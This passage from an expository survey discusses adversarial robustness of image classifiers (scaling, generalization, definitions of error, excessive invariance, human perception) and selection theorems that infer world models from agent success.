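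In a comparison with real data that they called highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with a smaller effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. They estimated that robust MNIST models need between 1 million and 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

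These estimates are weak evidence. More importantly, the theorem applies only to models that fit some of the noise in their labels, so the bound may not apply if training stops earlier. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped robustness. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other data distributions.

Smoothness also doesn't make a model correct. To show that about nd parameters are enough, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function that places a smooth bump of the correct height on each training point and is zero elsewhere. It fits the training set and changes slowly, but it acts as a lookup table and returns zero for most new inputs because they lie too far from every training point.

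### Classifiers outside the class

A learner normally picks a classifier from a fixed class, such as all neural networks of one design. Learning theorists measure the richness of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs its members can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner with enough examples can succeed by choosing the member with the fewest training errors.

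Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this guarantee fails under attack. A small version of their construction has six inputs, all with the correct label +1, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. The class has one classifier for every pair of inputs, which outputs +1 everywhere except at one point in each of the pair's two perturbation sets. No two classifiers share a faulty point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1.

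Suppose only four of the six inputs ever occur. One classifier has its faults near the two that never occur, so it is perfectly robust. A learner that has seen two of the four has no information about which of the other inputs occur. The training labels are all +1, so they don't help. If the learner places the two faults at random among the four inputs it hasn't seen, its classifier will be fragile, on average, on one of the four inputs that occur.

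For any number of training examples, a larger version of this construction makes a learner fail if it has to choose a classifier from the class. A learner allowed to go outside the class could answer +1 everywhere and make no mistakes. Montasser and colleagues prove that for any class of finite VC dimension, some method that may go outside the class learns robustly, although it sometimes needs a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) claims that bagging, which combines classifiers trained on random resamples of the data, needs far fewer examples.

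Ordinary adversarial training chooses from a fixed class, since it adjusts the weights of one network design. The theorem removes a general reason to expect this to succeed, because a learner can fit every training example robustly and still choose a classifier that isn't robust on new examples, even when the class contains one that is. It doesn't show that adversarial training fails on photographs, because the class in the proof is highly artificial.

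Computation can also be an obstacle to robust learning. *The four worlds hypothesis* describes a problem where one feature reveals the label, but an adversary can erase that feature. The remaining features also determine the label, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to learn how. But under a plausible assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can learn this relationship. *The four worlds hypothesis* acknowledges that the known problems of this kind are artificial.

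### More computation

Searching for adversarial examples adds a lot of computation to each training step. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that starting with a period of standard training cuts total computation by 8% to 25%, which is useful but small compared with the ninefold increase.

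To estimate what more computation could achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images. For images of a given quality, they fitted

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the rest are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and training set grow, while E remains at any scale. The fit suggested that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large and too few images. Following its recommendations, Bartoldson and colleagues trained the model that still leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table.

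The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. People also score about 90% on these altered images, by the researchers' estimate. To match them, a network would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training, which would take 25,000 modern processors roughly 3,000 years. The best model used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the curve about a billionfold beyond the data, and that data covers only one family of networks and one collection of images. The slow rate of improvement within the measured range is better supported than the exact limit, which deserves little confidence. Better training methods could change that rate.

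Results for language models look more encouraging, although the goal is easier. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training a text classifier needs before a strong attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. On spam detection, the computation needed grew with model size N as N^0.60, more slowly than the computation used for the model's original training. As a share of that original computation, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. But no model of any size reached the target when trained against a weaker attack.

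### Perturbations absent from training

If adversarial training taught a network what makes a cat a cat, the network should also withstand harmless changes that it never met in training. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of change. The first alters each value by up to 4/255. The second limits only the sum of the changes, to 2,000 brightness steps over the whole image, so an adversary can alter a few values a great deal. The third rotates the image by up to 30 degrees and moves it by up to three pixels. In the last two columns, the adversary picks whichever of two kinds does more damage to each image:

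| Training | Per-value change | Per-value or total change | Per-value change or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against per-value changes | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Against both kinds in the column | – | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Most of the robustness disappeared when the adversary could use a kind of change absent from training. Training against both kinds recovered much of it, but an adversary that combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller change to each value still reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

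Robustness to one kind of attack can rule out robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. One adversary shifts all the weak features slightly so that they point to the wrong label. Another reverses the strong feature and leaves the weak ones alone. With 10,000 weak features of mean 0.03y, the first adversary makes a total change of 600 but moves no feature by more than 0.06, while the second makes a total change of only 2. If an input's strong feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1, the true label could be +1 after the first attack or −1 after the second. The classifier cannot tell which attack occurred, so no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy against the two adversaries.

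On MNIST, a network's defense can closely fit the set of changes used in training. Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel had learned to ignore any brightness below a threshold. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so permitted changes to them had no effect. This explains why Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply once changes went a little beyond 0.3. An adversary limited by Euclidean length can also get past the threshold by making larger changes to fewer pixels. With a limit of 2, such an attack reduced the network's accuracy to 11.3%. The network had looked much more robust under PGD because the threshold hid the gradients that PGD uses.

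Random damage is less of a problem. In *Generalist++* (2025), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 75.20% on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with corruptions, such as blur and noise, that were not used in training. But that score is an average over many corruptions, with no adversary choosing among them. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) proposes a broader test with 23 kinds of change, some random and some adversarial.

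### Training images and new images

Adversarially trained networks can also fail on new images altered in the same ways as their training images. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. The two networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against two kinds of change reached 100% accuracy on their training images but only 61.1% and 65.7% on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised the training images because they couldn't learn features that were robust to both kinds of change.

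The gap was small on MNIST, so the method doesn't inevitably produce it. On photographs, though, the network has learned to classify correctly throughout the neighbourhoods of its training images, which is only part of what it needs to classify new ones. Adversarial training has given these networks a mechanism that succeeds on average over a harder set of inputs, with little sign that it is correct beyond that set. Once the loss under attack is close to zero on every training image, further training does almost nothing to favour a network that recognises cats in general over one that has memorised the neighbourhood of each cat image in the training set.

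## When a changed prediction counts as an error

Since nobody has a formula for g, the function that gives every photograph its right answer, researchers need some other way to decide when an attack has succeeded. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions in use. If f is the classifier, x the original input and x′ an altered version within the permitted distance, the attack succeeds when

- the prediction changes: f(x′) ≠ f(x)
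- the prediction differs from the original label: f(x′) ≠ g(x)
- the prediction differs from the true label of the altered input: f(x′) ≠ g(x′).

Under each definition, the adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has at least one such alteration. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy as 100% minus the risk under the original-label definition.

All three definitions agree if the classifier is right on every original input and no permitted change alters the true label. Otherwise they can disagree, as these cases with handwritten digits show:

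| True label, before and after | Classifier's answer, before and after | Prediction changed | Differs from original label | Differs from true label of altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 3, 5 | error | error | error |
| 3, 3 | 5, 3 | error | – | – |
| 3, 5 | 3, 5 | error | error | – |
| 3, 5 | 3, 3 | – | – | error |

The disagreement can be large. Diochnos and colleagues studied random strings of 100 bits, with rules that label a string "yes" only when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 20 of the bits. A classic learning algorithm starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1, and drops a requirement whenever a "yes" example violates it. Only about one string in a million is a "yes", so the training set almost never contains one and the algorithm keeps its starting rule. That rule labels practically every string "no", which is correct about 99.9999% of the time.

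Changing this rule's answer on a typical string takes about 50 flips, but it takes only about 10 to produce a string whose correct answer is "yes" and that the rule gets wrong. A perfect classifier changes its answer after about 10 flips because the correct answer has changed by then. If robustness is measured by changes in prediction, the useless rule is therefore five times as robust as the perfect classifier. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the true-label definition for this reason, although it requires knowing the true label g(x′).

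### Changes that a classifier ignores

The 100-bit rule fails because its output stays the same when the right answer changes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) identifies the same fault, called excessive invariance, in image classifiers.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" (Jacobsen et al., 2019) describes a network that loses no information, so it can run backwards from its outputs to an image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of its outputs are class scores, and the rest have no effect on the label. Running the network backwards from the class scores of one image and the remaining outputs of another produced an image that looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first. This network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs. A gradient search found images with nearly the same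 property for a standard ResNet-152.

A second experiment shows how training can produce this fault. Jacobsen and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit. A ResNet trained on these images made no training errors, but got 73.80% of test digits wrong when the extra pixel was missing. When the cue was a background texture instead, the error rate was 87.83% on test images whose textures no longer matched the digits. The digit's shape was visible in every image, but training did little to make the network learn it because the cue already predicted every label.

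They also tried a loss that discourages the network from leaving class information in its unused outputs. This reduced the invertible network's error rate without the pixel from 57.09% to 34.73%, which is still far worse than ordinary performance on MNIST.

### When the perturbation set is too large

Adversarial training can also cause excessive invariance. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give the argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into an image with a different true label. If a classifier is robust at x to all changes up to some larger limit ε, it gives the same answer to both images, so it must be wrong about one of them. Better training can't help, because any classifier that meets the training objective at x makes this error.

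A smaller limit avoids this problem but allows errors on larger changes that are harmless. In one example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is a change of Euclidean length 19, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible, so no single limit on Euclidean length treats both changes correctly.

An ideal measure of distance would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a measure could label each new image by its nearest labelled example and never be wrong. Choosing exactly the right perturbation set would therefore require the knowledge of g that training was supposed to provide.

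They tested the argument on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the nearest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the original to look more like it, within a limit. One version changed about 25 pixels by any amount. Others changed every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

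The last two columns show how often a network gave the new label that people gave, on altered digits whose label had changed:

| Alteration | Digits whose label changed for people | Ordinary network agrees with people | Adversarially trained network agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The middle row is the fairest test of the adversarially trained network because it was trained against changes of up to 0.3. In that row, its predictions never changed to match what people saw. The sets of images are small and the ordinary network also did poorly, but the pattern held at other training limits. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often, and even limits below 0.1 did some harm. An earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial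 Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), also found robust networks more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

The problem also occurred in a network with a certificate, a proof that it would keep the correct original label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and on those the network agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed correct answers only if the changes left the right answer the same.

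A change of 0.3 was enough to give 21 of the 100 digits a new label, even though MNIST's training images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart. Possible images of different digits can therefore be much closer together than those in the dataset. This weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that accuracy and robustness are compatible because image classes lie far apart.

MNIST contains few of the in-between images that would expose an overly robust network, which helps to explain how such a network can still score well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues add that some features in MNIST predict the label and persist through large changes to the image, but have little to do with what makes a digit what it is. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8. Such features are too robust, unlike the overly fragile ones that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

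### Errors on obvious and difficult images

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) labels images by calculation instead of human judgement. The task is to decide whether the curve in a generated image crosses itself. A program computes the answer from the points on the curve, so every image has a definite label. After training on 66 million images, a ResNet-34 classified 98.75% of new ones correctly.

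Pixel changes of Euclidean length 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced the model's accuracy to 12.86%. Many of the resulting errors were on curves with an obvious crossing. The researchers then altered the settings that generate the curve, rather than its pixels, and recomputed the true label after each change. Under the most damaging version of this attack, accuracy was still 94.8%.

The remaining errors were more understandable. About 53% of the network's ordinary test errors were on curves that a tiny change in the settings would move across the true boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. Errors from the attack on the settings also tended to be closer to that boundary than typical images. Kindermans and Staats call such mistakes excusable because people find the same images difficult.

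Training with random pixel noise raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were excusable. It worked less well on images with twice the resolution in each direction, where accuracy was 88.52% under an attack that changed each pixel by the same amount. Noise training has helped much less on photographs, as Kindermans and Staats acknowledge.

The result suggests that ordinary training with enough data can bring a network close to correctness on the images the generator produces, while leaving its answers on other images almost unconstrained. It doesn't fully settle where g comes from, because the program labels curves, and an image with altered pixels no longer corresponds exactly to any curve. Calling the network wrong on that image still requires assuming that the original label carries over.

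### How stable human judgement is

For photographs, g is usually defined by the labels people give. This works only if their judgement is stable, and several experiments have tested whether small alterations to a photograph can change it.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second. Alterations designed to fool several networks also led people to make more mistakes, such as often taking an altered cat for a dog. People can correct such mistakes when they have time to look properly, so the result is evidence against using quick glances to decide what counts as an error, but it provides little evidence about careful judgement.

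In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) gave people more time. They showed two altered versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. This shows that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks. But because people had to choose one of the two versions, the experiment doesn't show that these patterns would make them mislabel a picture, such as by calling a vase a cat.

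*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found much larger effects. The researchers trained networks adversarially against changes of Euclidean length up to 1, 3 or 10, then used those networks to design changes of length up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. A change of length 30, spread evenly, shifts each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps, so these changes aren't always invisible. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds often reported the attack's target category. Random changes of the same length had no effect on their answers.

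Whether those people were wrong depends on what the label records. If it records which animal was photographed, altering the file afterwards can't change it, and a person who reports a different animal has made an error. If it records what the picture looks like, the alteration has changed the right answer, and the person's answer is correct. The original-label definition gives the first result, and the true-label definition can give the second.

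The same question affects the usual CIFAR-10 test. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people keep the original label for only about 90% of the attacked images. A perfect score is probably the wrong target for this test, because a network with 100% robust accuracy would have to keep labels that people no longer give, as the certified MNIST network does.

Human judgment is therefore a good standard for many small changes, especially where careful observers agree, but nobody has shown that it is correct in the worst case. Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so all these attacks were designed on networks and then tried on people. The results give only an upper bound on human robustness, as they would for a classifier tested only with attacks designed for other models. Some inputs may have no right answer. Tramèr and colleagues allow for this by giving their ideal labeller a separate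 output for images that nobody could label, and for some of their altered digits, no answer got a 70% majority from the evaluators.

### Whether using an invisible pattern is a mistake

If people are an imperfect standard, a classifier that uses patterns they can't see isn't necessarily making a mistake. Buckner (2020) defends this possibility in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, starting from the finding that some fragile patterns predict labels on new photographs.

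Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits both "green" and "grue", so the puzzle is why we should expect emeralds seen after that date to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped our sense of which things are similar, favouring properties that helped our ancestors make predictions. That gives people some reason to trust the similarities they notice, but it doesn't show that other properties would predict less well. Buckner suggests that neural networks may have found others that also predict well. Similarly, birds with an extra type of colour receptor see real contrasts in plumage that most people can't.

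A pattern can also help predict something without being a real property of it. Buckner calls such patterns artifacts. A lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of where the light source was, but its appearance also depends on the lens, and someone who took it for an object in the scene would be wrong. A network's processing might similarly create artifacts from regularities in the images.

Buckner proposes several ways to tell whether a pattern is real or an artifact. Researchers could find out which design choices produce it, check whether very different methods also detect it, and test whether intervening on it changes anything else. Results on the second test are mixed. Fragile patterns often transfer between architectures, which is some evidence that they are real. But Li and colleagues found that patterns learned by predicting labels were much less useful to networks trained in other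 ways, as one would expect of an artifact.

Buckner's argument is most persuasive where human perception doesn't determine the right answer. AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, beat the best existing methods when it first entered an international competition. Buckner speculates that it may rely on complicated patterns spread across the whole protein. It would be unreasonable to call those patterns errors because people can't see them, since experiments can determine how the protein folds.

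The label "dog" is different, because people chose it to pick out a category they already understood. On the opposing view, a network that excludes many obvious dogs and includes many obvious non-dogs has learned some other category, which happens to match dogs on ordinary photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion. One reply is that the training labels fitted both categories, so whoever chose the data and the loss is at fault. That may be fair, but anyone who makes this reply accepts that the network learned the wrong category.

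Buckner also claims that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image "really" depicts. This seems right for images generated from scratch, but too strong for altered photographs. A photograph of a dog is still of a dog after an attacker adds a pattern that usually accompanies cats. Buckner's argument may excuse a network for relying on that pattern, which was good evidence before the attacker interfered, but the answer "cat" is still wrong.

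The two sides would disagree less if larger networks came to rely on the same features as people, and there is some evidence that this is happening. When a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, people classify it by shape about 96% of the time. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reports 87% for its largest image network, which is higher than for earlier networks. However, a network can classify these pictures mostly by shape and still fail under a targeted attack, so the result doesn't show that it has learned the intended category.

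How much the difference matters depends on how people use the network. Someone sorting holiday photographs will rarely meet an image on which the learned category and the intended one differ. But a powerful search for the input that the network scores highest as a "dog" is likely to find one, because it selects for high scores whether or not the input is a dog.

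## Theorems that infer internal structure from success in every situation

High test accuracy is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it, as research on image classifiers has shown. Selection theorems support stronger conclusions about an agent's internal structure because they start from stronger assumptions about its success. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal.

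*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme to find and improve theorems about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, machine learning or market competition will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth asks about an agent's "type signature", meaning what sort of thing its goals and its picture of the world are, and how they connect to each other and to its surroundings. Coherence theorems, an existing example, show that an agent behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some quantity if no alternative is strictly better than its choices.

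*Selection Theorems* allows this programme to include theorems that don't mention selection and only state a property of the best agents, or of most of the good ones. The theorems below are of this kind. They show what follows if an agent succeeds, so anyone who applies them to a trained system also needs evidence that training produces the required success.

### The good regulator theorem

One of the oldest results on Wentworth's list concerns regulators, such as thermostats. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system whose state s varies with fixed probabilities p(s). A regulator responds to the state with an action r, and the two together determine an outcome z. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

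H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log p(z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could then favour whichever outcome is already more common overall, which would lower the entropy. For example, going from a 60–40 split between two outcomes to a 70–30 split lowers it from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator leaves no room for improvement, so all its responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome.
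2. Any extra responses to that state are therefore unnecessary. Keeping only one gives an equally good regulator whose action is a function of the state, r = h(s).

Conant and Ashby call this simplest kind of regulator a model of the system. They acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but describe those as unnecessarily complex.

However, the function h can be constant. Suppose weather affects the temperature of a room only through an open window. A regulator that always keeps the window shut holds the temperature steady, so the entropy is zero and the regulator is optimal. It counts as a model of the weather even though it contains no information about the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that such a regulator isn't meaningful evidence of a model.

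The theorem also assumes a single distribution, p(s). Conant and Ashby let it change slowly over time, but the best function h then changes with it. The theorem doesn't require the regulator to work well under a distribution it hasn't been fitted to.

### Optimal play in many games

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also from 2021, Wentworth tried to repair the theorem. One fault he found is that the original proof gives the regulator the true state as its input, so a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model.

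Wentworth partly repairs the theorem by giving the regulator only indirect data x about the state and by replacing low entropy with high expected utility as the goal, where utility measures how good an outcome is. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as though it had worked out the probability of every state given x and based its choice on those probabilities alone. This is still a claim about behaviour, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that neither the original theorem nor this version establishes anything about internal structure.

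To reach a conclusion about structure, Wentworth gives the regulator a memory. The regulator sees x, stores some information M about it, and then receives further data y, which determine the game it is playing, that is, which actions pay off in which states. Using only M and y, it must play every game optimally while storing as little information as possible. The games must also be varied enough that whenever two values of x imply different probabilities for the state, at least one game has a different best action for each value. Under these conditions, M must encode the probabilities of the states given x and nothing else.

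For example, suppose a forecaster's instruments give one of three readings, which imply a 20%, 60% or 90% chance of rain. Later, someone offers a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The ticket is worth buying when its price is below the chance of rain. If the price is always 0.50, the forecaster can store the 60% and 90% readings the same way, because buying is right in both cases. If the price is sometimes 0.75, the forecaster must store them differently. If the price varies enough, the forecaster must store each probability the instruments can imply differently. But if two readings both imply 60%, the forecaster doesn't need to remember which one occurred.

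*Some Existing Selection Theorems* lists this result as the Gooder Regulator Theorem. The theorem measures the regulator's success by expected utility, which is an average, but a regulator can reach the highest possible average only by playing optimally in every game that has some chance of occurring. A regulator that only has to come close to that average can play some games badly. For example, if the price of 0.75 comes up once in a million offers, a forecaster who stores the 60% and 90% readings in the same way loses almost nothing on average.

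### Low regret under every local intervention

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, allow for agents that aren't optimal. They model the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and gives the probability of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. The agent sees some of the variables and makes a decision. Its regret is the highest possible expected utility minus its own.

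The agent must cope with local interventions, which are changes to the environment that replace the value v of a variable with f(v), where f can't depend on any other variable. A local intervention might set a variable to a constant or move an object a fixed distance across an image. A mixture of interventions carries out each one with a given probability, so it can add random noise to a variable.

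The theorem assumes that the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, not just on average. The agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect its utility. When δ is small, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and when δ is zero the model is exact. The result holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities and the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the agent's utility.

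The proof relies on finding mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose, for example, that a label is 1 with unknown probability p, and the agent must guess it without seeing anything. Someone sets the label to 0 with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The chance of a 1 is now (1 − q)p, and the best guess changes from 1 to 0 when this falls below one half. If an optimal agent switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch between about q = 0.34 and q = 0.41, so the estimate of p would be between 0.76 and 0.84.

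Interventions can also reveal the direction of causation. Fever and infection occur together in medical records, but the records alone don't show which causes the other. Suppose a doctor arrives on a ward where nurses have cooled every patient with ice baths. Infection causes fever, so a normal temperature on this ward is no longer evidence that a patient is healthy. A doctor who thought fever caused infection would conclude that the baths had cured the patients. To make good decisions under changes like this, the doctor needs causal knowledge as well as correlations.

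### A limited failure rate on every goal

Richens and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, and an action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P. The agent can see the current state and can reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

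The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on each goal. Its choices on either-or goals then reveal P:

1. Offer the agent a choice between two tasks, each involving N trials of action a in state s. It can start with action a and then try to reach s′ in at most k of the trials, or start with a different action b and then try to reach s′ in more than k of them.
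2. See which action it takes at the start, since this shows which task it has chosen.
3. Repeat this for every k from 0 to N. The best agent switches to "at most k" when k reaches the median number of successes, which is close to NP.
4. Divide the value of k at the switch by N to estimate P.

Suppose P = 0.5 and N = 50. There is a 55.6% chance of more than 24 successes and a 44.4% chance of at most 24. With δ = 0.1, the agent needs a success rate of at least 0.9 × 55.6% = 50%, so at k = 24 it has to choose "more than 24". At k = 25 the percentages are reversed and it has to choose "at most 25". The estimate is therefore 25/50 = 0.5, which equals P. If δ were 0.3, the agent could switch at 24, 25 or 26, and the estimate would lie between 0.48 and 0.52.

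An either-or goal with N trials has depth 2N + 1. For any P and δ, and any depth n above 1, the theorem limits the error in the estimate to

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is √(0.5/90), or about 0.07. The formula is looser than the calculation for 50 trials because it has to cover every case. With P still at 0.5, it gives these limits:

| Greatest goal depth (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest error in the estimate |
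|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Any | 1 | No limit |

Even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned accurate probabilities if the bound holds for sufficiently deep goals. But at δ = 1 the theorem implies nothing about the agent, because the bound only requires a chance of success of at least zero, which every agent has.

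One bad goal is enough to raise δ to 1. Suppose an agent performs as well as possible on 9,999 goals and always fails on another that it could have achieved. Its average failure rate is 0.01%, but δ is a limit for every goal, so it must be 1. The proof relies on only a small set of either-or goals, so failing a goal outside that set doesn't affect the guarantee. Always failing one inside it removes the guarantee, even though Richens and colleagues' experiments suggest that such an agent's policy can still contain a good model.

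The guarantee is also weak for improbable events. If P = 0.001, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 as before, the error can be as large as 0.0047, so a model that gives the event zero probability is well within the limit. An agent can therefore do well on every goal up to that depth without having learned how often rare events occur.

The theorem also does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for such goals need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work.

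The theorems differ in the range of situations that they cover and the level of success that they require:

| Theorem | Where the agent must succeed | Required success | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | One distribution of states | Lowest possible entropy | The simplest such regulator's action is a function of the state, possibly a constant one |
| Wentworth's repair | Every game in a rich set | Optimal play with the smallest possible memory | The memory contains the probabilities of the states |
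| Richens and Everitt | Every mixture of local interventions | Regret of at most δ | The policies determine an approximate causal model |
| Richens and colleagues | Every goal up to depth n | Failure rate of at most δ | The policy determines approximate transition probabilities |

In both of the newer theorems, "determine" means that someone who knew how the agent would act in each case could calculate the model. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model to plan. They also note that adapting to changed environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Transition probabilities generally don't reveal which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, and an agent doesn't need to know this to pursue new goals.

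### An image classifier as the agent

Image classification fits the setting of Richens and Everitt. The decision is the predicted label, and the utility can be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The prediction doesn't change what is in the photograph. Their example of supervised learning has an arrow from the label to the features, which makes sense for photographs because the presence of a cat affects the pixels. They also list adversarial robustness among the shifts that interventions can represent.

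An attack on a fixed classifier can be written as a local intervention f. For an image x, f(x) is an altered version of x, within the permitted limit, for which the classifier gives a different answer, or x itself if a search finds no such version. The usual attack uses the correct label to choose how to alter the image, which would break the rule that f can't depend on another variable. This version uses the classifier's original answer, which depends only on x. The label causes the image and not the reverse, so the original label is still correct after the image is altered.

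An ordinary classifier has high regret under this intervention. If it was right on 95% of the original images and the search succeeds on all of those, it is now right on at most the other 5%, where the attack may accidentally correct its errors. A better policy exists, since Mądry and colleagues' robust network classified 86.0% of such altered images correctly. The ordinary classifier's regret is therefore about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, too high to satisfy any useful regret bound.

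This argument treats the whole image as one variable. If each pixel were a separate variable, the change to one pixel would depend on the others and the attack would not be local. But Richens and Everitt point out that mixtures of interventions can produce any joint distribution of the variables. Someone could therefore set the label and every pixel to values drawn at random from their joint distribution under the attack.

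The theorem requires far more than high robust accuracy. A classifier that stayed correct under every pixel change of up to 8/255 would also need low regret under fog, rotation, changes in how common each label is, and every other local intervention on the label or image. Richens and Everitt expect that success on a smaller set of shifts would still imply some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

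If a classifier did meet the full requirement, the theorem's conclusion would include the probability of each possible image given its label. These probabilities would be exact if the classifier had zero regret, but any regret would make the conclusion much weaker for photographs. There are so many possible images that almost every one has a probability extremely close to zero, so a model that assigned zero to all of them could still be within the permitted error.

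### Whether the agent knows which shift has occurred

Richens and Everitt's agent knows which shift has occurred. Its policy takes a description of the shift, σ, as an input along with whatever it observes. An attacked classifier receives only the altered image. The two requirements are

- informed agent: for every σ, the policy it uses when it knows σ has regret of at most δ
- uninformed agent: one policy has regret of at most δ for every σ.

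An informed agent receives a description of the shift and can then choose its policy, whereas an attacker can study a finished classifier and choose the shift that harms it most. Succeeding without the description is harder, so Richens and Everitt extend their theorem to uninformed agents that succeed under all the shifts. Such an agent would also succeed if it received the description and ignored it.

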